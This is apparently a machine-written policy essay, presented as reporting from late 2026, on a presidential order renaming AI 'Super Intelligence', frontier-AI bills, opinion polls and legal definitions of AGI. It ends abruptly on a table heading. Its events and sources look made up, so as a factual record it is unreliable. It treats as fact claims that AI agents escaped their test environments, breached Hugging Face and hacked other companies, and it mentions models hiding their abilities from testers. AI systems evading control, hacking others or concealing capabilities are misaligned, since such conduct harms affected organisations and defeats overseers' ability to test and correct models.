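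Trump's order applies the name "Super Intelligence" to a legal category that includes both GPT-6 Astra and spam filters. The name suggests something stronger than "artificial general intelligence", a term researchers settled on in 2001 when they wanted a name that excluded spam filters.

Trump had already used the same definition as "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" in a January 2025 order, which is included in CounselStack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of the relevant chapter of law. That order's wording is unchanged, so two presidential orders now in force use different names for the same machines.

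### What the order covers

The order applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that aren't laws. Acts of Congress and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). An Energy Department official who announced a grant in October should have written "SI", but a grant agreement signed in August could keep "AI". The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee also keeps its name, because Congress set it in a statute, which the president can't change by order.

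Nor did the order change which technologies federal law covers. Wiley notes that this would take new legislation.

### Sixty days to write a definition

The order did start work on such legislation. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and consider changes to the existing definition of AI. No proposal seems to have become public by the end of November, though Kratsios may have sent one to the White House privately. The old definition was still in place when Giella explained the term on December 6.

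The drafting might be hard. Kratsios could simply keep the present definition and change the name, but if Congress passed that, a spam filter would legally count as Super Intelligence. Or he could reserve the name for systems that outperform people. He would then need a test for this, and agencies would need another word for all the weaker systems, because the order tells them to stop using "AI".

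Changing the definition of AI itself could have wider effects. Congress wrote the definition for one chapter of law about national AI research, and the official text on govinfo begins "In this chapter". Trump's orders borrow it, and other rules can do the same. If Congress narrowed it to systems better than the best humans, ordinary AI might fall outside the research programmes that Congress created to study it. To avoid that, Congress would have to amend each affected law or leave the old definition alone.

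Wiley expects the proposal to be guided by Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, in which he praised the technology's economic promise and opposed new international bodies that might hold it back. The speech reveals a good deal about the administration's policy but is little help in deciding which programs should count as Super Intelligence.

### Two names on the same page

Officials have mostly complied, according to Giella, but both names now appear side by side. On its page about Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

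On October 8, Trump wrote on Truth Social that people who still said "artificial intelligence" were "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, reported that his own White House was still using the term. The web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order has also carried a menu listing "Lead the World in AI" among the president's top priorities.

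These slips are not very important, since readers can work out that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing. The greater risk is to people who rely on technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, announced that it was updating its communications to include the new term. Wiley warns that federal language could diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance rules, all of which say "AI".

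### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

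The Force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. But it has no budget and no authority from Congress, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can hold meetings and ask for cooperation, but can't fine a company or order one to stop a training run.

Some of the Force's leaders have real power through their other jobs. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing group METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. He could have done that without the Force or the new name. Being on the Force is awkward for him because he has to coordinate with two companies he is investigating.

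Giella credits Clayton's group with new guidance on corporate compliance, which would be a concrete achievement. But the guidance came from the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, so Giella may have confused two bodies with similar names.

### The accord

Technology executives came to the White House on the day Trump signed the order, and several signed a separate safety accord, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The two men who had announced AGI's arrival earlier that month both signed, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

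The accord is one page long and has no penalties or timetable, according to Stan. The government could criticise a company that broke it but could not enforce it. A Deadline report called the accord "morally binding", according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

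The accord could have mattered more than the name because it concerned what companies do. The rebrand probably contributed little to it. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, and the public had been learning about AI systems that escaped control. Those events gave the White House and the companies enough reason to be seen agreeing on something.

### California keeps "AI"

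Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order the next day telling California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". The governor's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), called this "declaring the obvious" and included his joke that super intelligence was clearly not coming from the White House.

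If a company sells the same document-sorting program to a federal agency and to California, one customer may now call it SI and the other AI. This is a nuisance, but neither order changes what the program is allowed to do.

By contrast, the bills Newsom signed with his order put requirements on employers. One stops them from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, and another requires them to disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. A warehouse that lets software choose whom to fire will have to change its practice, and would have to even if California had adopted Trump's term.

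Congress may not adopt the name either. In early December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not say "SI" for AI in general. He made an exception for the most advanced language models, if they had reached or nearly reached "the high bar of super intelligence". One member can't guarantee what all 535 will do, but if he is right, the new name will stay out of federal statutes, which matter most in court.

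### Why change the name?

The administration says that stronger systems deserve a better name. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that the new term reflects a shift already under way in the industry. This argument has some merit, because a name that people associate with fakery could lead them to underestimate machines that can now prove theorems and break into computer networks.

But the order's scope suggests that accuracy was not the aim. Its reasons describe frontier models, yet it applies the name to every program covered by a much older definition, not just to the strong systems. It also reuses what Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls "an existing term of art". Some experts told the military press that the label was more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Even Astra falls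 well short of superintelligence in the technical sense.

A second explanation is that Trump wanted to get rid of an unpopular label. Politico, quoted by Political Wire, described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". AI had an image problem. In a poll from May 29 to June 1, 65% of Americans said it was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*. The timing fits this explanation, as does an online vote in which both options were flattering.

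"Super Intelligence" was a strange name to choose if the goal was to reassure people, and Trump may have wanted it to inspire pride more than calm. Safety campaigners have warned about superintelligence for years, and Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey were somewhat more cautious about "Superhuman AI" than about "Expert-level AI", though the questions also differed in other ways. Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

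The most worrying possibility is that the name will make it unclear what laws aimed at real superintelligence cover. The day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If everything from Astra to a spam filter is called Super Intelligence, opponents could make such a ban sound absurd by asking whether it would outlaw spam filters.

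Trump probably didn't choose the name to confuse people about the ban, since he also offered his followers "superior intelligence", which would have caused much less confusion. The name also wouldn't change how a court reads a well-drafted law. If Congress banned systems that can do specified things, the ban would apply whatever the executive branch called them.

The confusion would become a legal problem if Congress wrote the broad meaning of Super Intelligence into one statute and then used the term in a later law without redefining it. Judges might have to decide whether a rule written for the most dangerous systems also covered ordinary software. Kratsios's proposal therefore matters more than any changes agencies have made to their websites.

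Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), an opinion piece by Jason Blazakis, argues that the change is about more than words because it drew Trump into the debate over whether AI will lead to utopia or disaster. That overstates the order's significance, because people on both sides of that debate mean machines that outthink the best human minds by "super intelligence", and the order's definition doesn't require a machine to outthink anyone.

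Rebranding fits the evidence better than the other explanations. It accounts for the speed of the renaming, the online vote and the anger at people who kept using the old name, none of which had much to do with describing machines accurately.

### Can a new name change what people believe?

The order nearly isolated the effect of the label, because the technology and its legal definition stayed the same. Such comparisons are hard to find in AI policy. So far, the new name by itself has changed the wording of federal documents and provoked a contrary order in California. It has not given companies new duties or agencies new powers.

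This makes the order weak evidence that belief drives policy. If anything, the government meant the order to change what people think of AI, which could work on some of them. If voters take their cues from politicians they trust, as in John Zaller's theory of opinion, Trump's supporters should be the first to adopt the name, and perhaps also the idea that AI is already super.

No pollster seems to have tested this by early December. The label experiment proposed earlier would test it, with "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" as the two labels. Pollsters who simply switch to "Super Intelligence" in their regular surveys won't know whether a change in the answers came from the name or from a real change of opinion.

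The nearest evidence comes from another Trump rebranding, of the Department of Defense as the Department of War. In a YouGov poll reported in the Miami Herald's *Department of War?*, 72% of Americans said they were more likely to call it the Department of Defense. The new name had not caught on even among Republicans. "AI" should be at least as hard to replace, because it is short, people use it every day, and companies have put it in the names of thousands of products.

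## Did the September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived move legislation?

Congress had tougher AI proposals before it in December 2026 than in August. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) described three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Each would let the federal government block a dangerous model. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang had announced AGI's arrival three months earlier. Their announcements may have alarmed people, who then put pressure on Congress, but the timing also fits several other explanations.

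### From July to December

People were demanding tighter control of AI before the September claims. In July, OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. That month the Massachusetts Senate was considering a bill requiring major AI developers to write safety frameworks, and three-quarters of the state's voters favoured a commission to help regulate AI companies, according to GBH (2026), a Boston broadcaster. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

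On September 3, OpenAI released Astra and Brockman made his claim about AGI. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Huang's post followed that weekend. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of it happening within a decade above 10%, but thought the risk from existing models was low.

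Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that month, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that executives wanted to give regulation time to catch up, while President Trump resisted because he thought China would gain an advantage. Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the United Nations on September 22, and Sanders and Casar presented their bill the next day.

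Democrats made gains in the November midterm elections. Later that month, Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture". Two of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe appeared in the week before their article.

### What Sanders and Casar blamed

Sanders and Casar did not cite AGI's arrival among their reasons for the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked other companies. They also objected that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its breach, that people had used AI to create new viruses, and that the companies had broken promises to stop or pause development if it became unsafe.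 Casar mentioned how far AI had come since the first ChatGPT, but his point was that companies could no longer control it.

The two main parts of Sanders's September proposal, a pause and a ban, were in his papers more than five months before Brockman spoke. A draft of his bill for a moratorium on data centres, dated March 24 and published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes a call for AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and another for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence".

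The ban's wording would nevertheless make AGI's arrival very important. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. If Brockman and Huang were right about Astra, the bill would ban it, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

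In their announcement, the sponsors also described their target as systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Axios reported that Sanders wrote on X of a mind "smarter than any human". A system that only equalled people would fit the summary but neither of these descriptions. If the arrival claims had inspired the ban, Sanders and Casar would probably have argued that it covered Astra and chosen a definition that made this clear. Their loose wording suggests that they were thinking about loss of control and treated the exact level of intelligence as a detail.

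Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had used a similar standard a year earlier. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, his bill would create a programme to assess, among other things, systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains. It went to a Senate committee on September 29, 2025, so it could not have been a reaction to Astra.

### The bills with better prospects

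Sanders and Casar want to ban a technology that most of the industry is trying to build, so their bill is unlikely to pass soon. Other legislators have proposed having a regulator oversee it. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late July, Trahan's FRONTIER Act was before the House as H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says it could become the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing frontier AI.

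| Proposal | Sponsors | Public by | Form in early December | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | September 2025 | Bill in committee | Federal assessment of advanced systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | July 2026 | Revised bill | New regulator, with the lightest rules of the three December proposals |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | September 2026 | Bill, not enacted | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |
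| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | December 2026 | Bill, not enacted | New regulator that must approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | December 2026 | Discussion draft | New regulator with power to block dangerous models |

Hashim and colleagues call the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals the strongest to date. The Sanders bill is harsher, but the other two describe in more detail how the government would test models.

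The biggest change since June is that none of the three December proposals would override stronger state rules, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The arrival claims could have contributed, because a legislator who thinks AGI is here may be less willing to stop states from regulating it. But the June draft was a compromise with a Republican, whose party had spent more than a year trying to restrict state AI laws. Democrats wrote most of the December proposals after a good election and had less reason to compromise.

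The Trump administration had also been moving towards checks on new models. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump was considering a government review of models before their release, which would reverse his hands-off approach. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. So Schiff's licensing rule, one of the strictest provisions in the December proposals, builds on an idea the White House was considering four months before the arrival claims.

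Amodei's plan also overlaps with the three proposals. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. All of these measures respond to how fast AI is improving, and a legislator could support them while thinking that AGI is still years away.

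Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is worth taking seriously, because a rich company can afford evaluators and paperwork that a start-up can't. But rules for frontier laboratories would apply mainly to Anthropic and a few rivals of similar size, and a compulsory wait would hurt the leading companies most. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to check the details of Amodei's plan, but not to reject it.

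### Had the public already made up its mind?

Quinnipiac University has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in their daily lives.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Opinion of AI clearly worsened in the eleven months to March 2026. That month's Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the two-point fall by September could easily be chance. Over the same eleven months, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Between March and September, Americans heard about the breach of Hugging Face, the release of Astra, the claims that AGI had arrived and the researchers' warnings, but their overall view of AI's effect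 on their lives hardly changed.

People could still have become more afraid of losing control of AI, since that fear is different from expecting harm in daily life. In September, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a threat to human survival, but a single result can't show whether that fear had grown.

Polls on the pace of AI don't show a surge either. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Around the start of June, YouGov had found 65% giving much the same answer. The two pollsters asked different questions, so comparing them could miss a small change. Results can also vary widely between polls. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*,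 reported on September 16 that only half of voters in another survey thought AI was developing too fast.

Americans also preferred safety to speed well before Astra. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if it took longer, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Demand Progress (2025), which campaigns for AI regulation, cites a Gallup finding that 80% wanted the government to put safety first even if that slowed development. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, another campaigning group, lists a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 80% of voters favoured a careful approach. Campaigners choose polls that help them, but these two groups didn't conduct the polls they cite. Support for independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll was a little higher, at 86%, perhaps because the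 question was more specific.

The poll that helped Sanders most came from Data for Progress, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about his bill within a week of its announcement. Temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently banning superintelligence had the support of 68%, while 25% were opposed. Even among Republicans, 63% were in favour.

That result probably overstates how many people want AI development to stop, because voters could only accept or reject the pause and the ban together. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development. Stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety was the choice of 30%, while 47% chose slowing down. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop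 it. Many people seem to back a pause when the alternative is to oppose the bill, but to prefer something milder when a pollster offers it.

In June, 68% of Americans had also supported a formal review process for advanced models, according to WFLA Orlando's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). A review is a much weaker measure than a ban, so the identical figures suggest that some respondents were expressing general unease about AI rather than a considered view of either policy. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds strongly favour a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. The December proposals would create something quite close to both.

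Legislators who wanted to regulate AI therefore already had public support in the spring. The arrival claims may have made voters care more about the issue without changing many minds, but these polls didn't measure how much AI mattered to voters compared with issues like the cost of living.

### Too many causes in one autumn

At least five other things could have pushed Congress towards regulation in the same months. One is that AI improved, as Astra's test results and OpenAI's new proofs showed. A legislator who read about those results but never saw the term AGI could still have concluded that the government needed to test such systems.

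The safety incidents explain the proposals better than the AGI claims do. The sponsors of the ban cited the incidents, which happened before the claims and involved the kind of danger that testing and blocking models could reduce. The warnings from researchers and executives also explain the proposals well, especially for legislators who had trusted the industry to object if anything was wrong. Sanders cited these warnings, writing that "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity.

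More people worry about jobs, but that worry explains less of what is in the bills. By March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025, and Fortune reported in May that 80% wanted the government to start preparing workers. Blocking a model that could attack computer networks would not help Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told Ortutay and Sanders he could imagine self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock.

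Data centres probably did more than the AGI claims to get AI into election campaigns. In March, Quinnipiac found that Americans opposed having one in their community by 65% to 24%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% against new data centres in their area and 21% in favour. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August partly by appealing to this opposition, and in September he was also calling for a pause on AI models. Voters who dislike data centres because of their electricity bills can therefore help elect someone who wants to restrict frontier AI.

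Timing cannot separate these causes. Let ΔP be the change in policy since the summer, ΔC the change in capability, ΔB the change in belief that AGI has arrived, and ΔW the change in incidents and warnings. A very simple model is

ΔP = a·ΔC + b·ΔB + w·ΔW

where a, b and w measure how strongly each cause affects policy. Suppose Congress went from one serious frontier bill to three, so that ΔP is 2, and suppose each cause rose by one unit. Then a + b + w = 2. Setting b to 2 and the others to zero makes belief responsible for everything, while setting b to zero makes it responsible for nothing, and the dates fit both answers perfectly. Adding jobs and data centres only makes the problem worse.

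July comes closest to separating the AGI claims from the other possible causes, because it had incidents and warnings but not yet Brockman's claim or Huang's post about Astra. The employees' letter and the Massachusetts debate also came that month, and the FRONTIER Act was public by the end of it. This is decent evidence that proposals to oversee frontier AI didn't depend on the claims. A test of whether claims alone prompt legislation is harder to find. In late August, Huang said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, and no legislator seems to have responded with a bill, but a qualified remark on an earnings call is a weak test.

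### The same models seen from London and Beijing

Britain and China faced the same frontier models and heard the same claims, yet they made different choices.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham sounds at least as worried as most members of Congress, but *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, in Business Quarter, reports that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

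On October 16, before Burnham spoke, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Such controls also make sense for a government that regards its AI as valuable and doesn't want rivals to have all of it.

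In November an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. China's economic planning agency had just promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems. Sanders has similar fears and wants to ban superintelligence, but China's government is mostly trying to set standards while its companies keep building AI.

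Neither the models' capability nor the claims that AGI had arrived can explain the differences between Washington, London and Beijing, because the models were the same and people in all three capitals could read the claims. The differences must come from things like political institutions, commercial interests and what officials expect AI to do next. But comparing the three capitals can't show whether the new models or the claims pushed all three governments to act in the same season. Burnham and Qiushi both emphasised a future in which AI escapes control or improves itself, which is closer to the American researchers' warnings than to Huang's announcement.

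### Agenda, bills and laws

AI moved up the congressional agenda in September. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, published on September 14, Bullis (2026) noted that legislators had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more broadly willing to regulate but expected progress to be slow.

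Politicians also had electoral reasons to talk about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how Trump was handling it, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that the ban's supporters wanted it to be a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates, and quotes Sanders as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." The arrival claims probably had a small effect on the agenda. They may have added a little attention, mainly by getting more coverage for Astra, but if Brockman and Huang had kept quiet, legislators would still have had the breach, the resignations, the executives' calls for a slowdown and an election in November.

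The claims had even less visible effect on what the bills contain. Hawley's bill and the FRONTIER Act predate them, the ban's sponsors gave other reasons, and the White House was already considering reviews of new models in May. The strongest sign of influence is the move away from overriding state laws, but the incidents and the election explain that move at least as well. Staff emails or memoirs might well show that a sponsor changed a draft because of Brockman or Huang, which would change this judgement.

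Congress does not seem to have passed any statute on frontier AI between the claims and early December. The proposals that get furthest often address harms people can already see. For example, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026, according to a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026). California's new rules on AI in the workplace became law in September, but legislators almost certainly approved them before Astra came out, because the state's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after August 31 in an even-numbered year.

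The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The instruction could change what companies do sooner than any of the bills, but Congress has given the Force no powers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

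## Should laws depend on whether AGI has been reached?

Members of Congress who reintroduce the frontier AI bills in January 2027 will have to choose a legal trigger, the condition that brings a duty or right into force. They could make duties begin when a company reaches AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar condition in their contract for years, but dropped it about four months before Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived.

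### The AGI clause

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The clause was meant to stop a business partner from misusing a very powerful machine, but it also gave OpenAI a possible way out of the deal.

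The companies needed a definition they could apply. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

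Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a different thing. Under this definition, a mediocre but very popular product might count as AGI, while a brilliant system sold at cost never would. The wording also left room for argument, because the two companies could have disagreed about whether a system that had earned $20 billion was able to earn the other $80 billion.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what test they would use, though several rights still depended on their verdict.

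| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue | End |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including as the only cloud host for OpenAI's programming interface | Continue | End |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Last until 2030 at the latest | End |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Last through 2032 | Last through 2032, with safety guardrails |

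Suppose the revenue share was worth $10 billion a year. A verdict one year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft would lose the same amount, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI and would get roughly $2.7 billion back through the value of its shares. Its net loss of about $7.3 billion would depend on when a few experts decided that a disputed word applied. They would have no accepted test to use, and the losing side would have good reason to challenge their definition.

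The panel does not seem to have issued a ruling. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* gives the same interpretation.

In September, reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to the account Siegler quotes, he replied that the term no longer had a contract attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". By then, declaring AGI would not have released OpenAI from any payments, but OpenAI also didn't have to convince a panel.

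A law would probably reverse the incentive to declare AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it under its contract with Microsoft, but doing so could lead to 20 years in prison under the Sanders–Casar ban, whose summary covers AI that merely matches people. Executives would therefore adopt a stricter definition of AGI. A law would also be harder to revise, since OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their terms within six months and Congress rarely acts that quickly.

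### What sets off a duty

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 defines superintelligence as AI that meets three conditions, or could easily be modified to meet all three. The system can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". It may also be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

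A law that defined AGI by its ability to work alone, match people in most domains and change itself would be hard to apply to GPT-6 Astra. The model can reportedly work alone for hours, though not reliably. Researchers can't settle whether it matches people in most domains. If the law covered systems that could "potentially" or "plausibly" change themselves, lawyers would argue for years over what those words mean.

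The bill would apply without anyone having to answer these questions. Its duties begin when a developer uses more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) to train a system. The developer must then submit to federal testing or pay at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence is only a subject for the programme to study, along with options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. This is a sensible way to use a disputed word, since officials can study whether superintelligence is coming without first deciding that it has arrived.

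Two laws already set thresholds based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Duties for such models began in August 2025, and the law gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

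Astra almost certainly exceeds both the European and Californian compute thresholds. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of full speed, together they would do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough to pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about 29. An inspector could check this from electricity bills and computer logs without having to decide what intelligence is.

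Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same training compute. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Fixed thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below both thresholds. The California Legislature concedes in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

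Legislators can plan for thresholds going out of date. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act, and California's technology department has to suggest updates every year from 2027. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would have no effect until Congress passed a resolution approving it. That protects companies from an overeager official, but the threshold could easily be out of date for years.

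A law could instead depend on what a model can do in tests. OpenAI's rating of Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity shows how this might work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that both versions of the model block its most advanced hacking abilities. But OpenAI chose the threshold and gave the rating. Brockman said the US government had looked at Astra and asked for no changes, though that review is voluntary and expressly isn't an approval. In Europe, Constantin adds, the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

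If a "Critical" rating brought heavy legal duties, developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly. Independent testers would help, but failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The model might also hide what it can do, which Hawley and Blumenthal defined as "scheming behavior".

The last option is to wait for harm. SB 53 uses harm to define what developers must guard against. The threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis, is a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the law also covers damage above $1 billion. These figures will mean much the same in ten years, but a law that applied only after 50 deaths would not protect the first 50 people. Someone also has to notice the harm, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its own models' breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025)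 criticizes the Californian law because its enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

| Trigger | Who decides | Does Astra set it off? | How a company could avoid it | How it ages |
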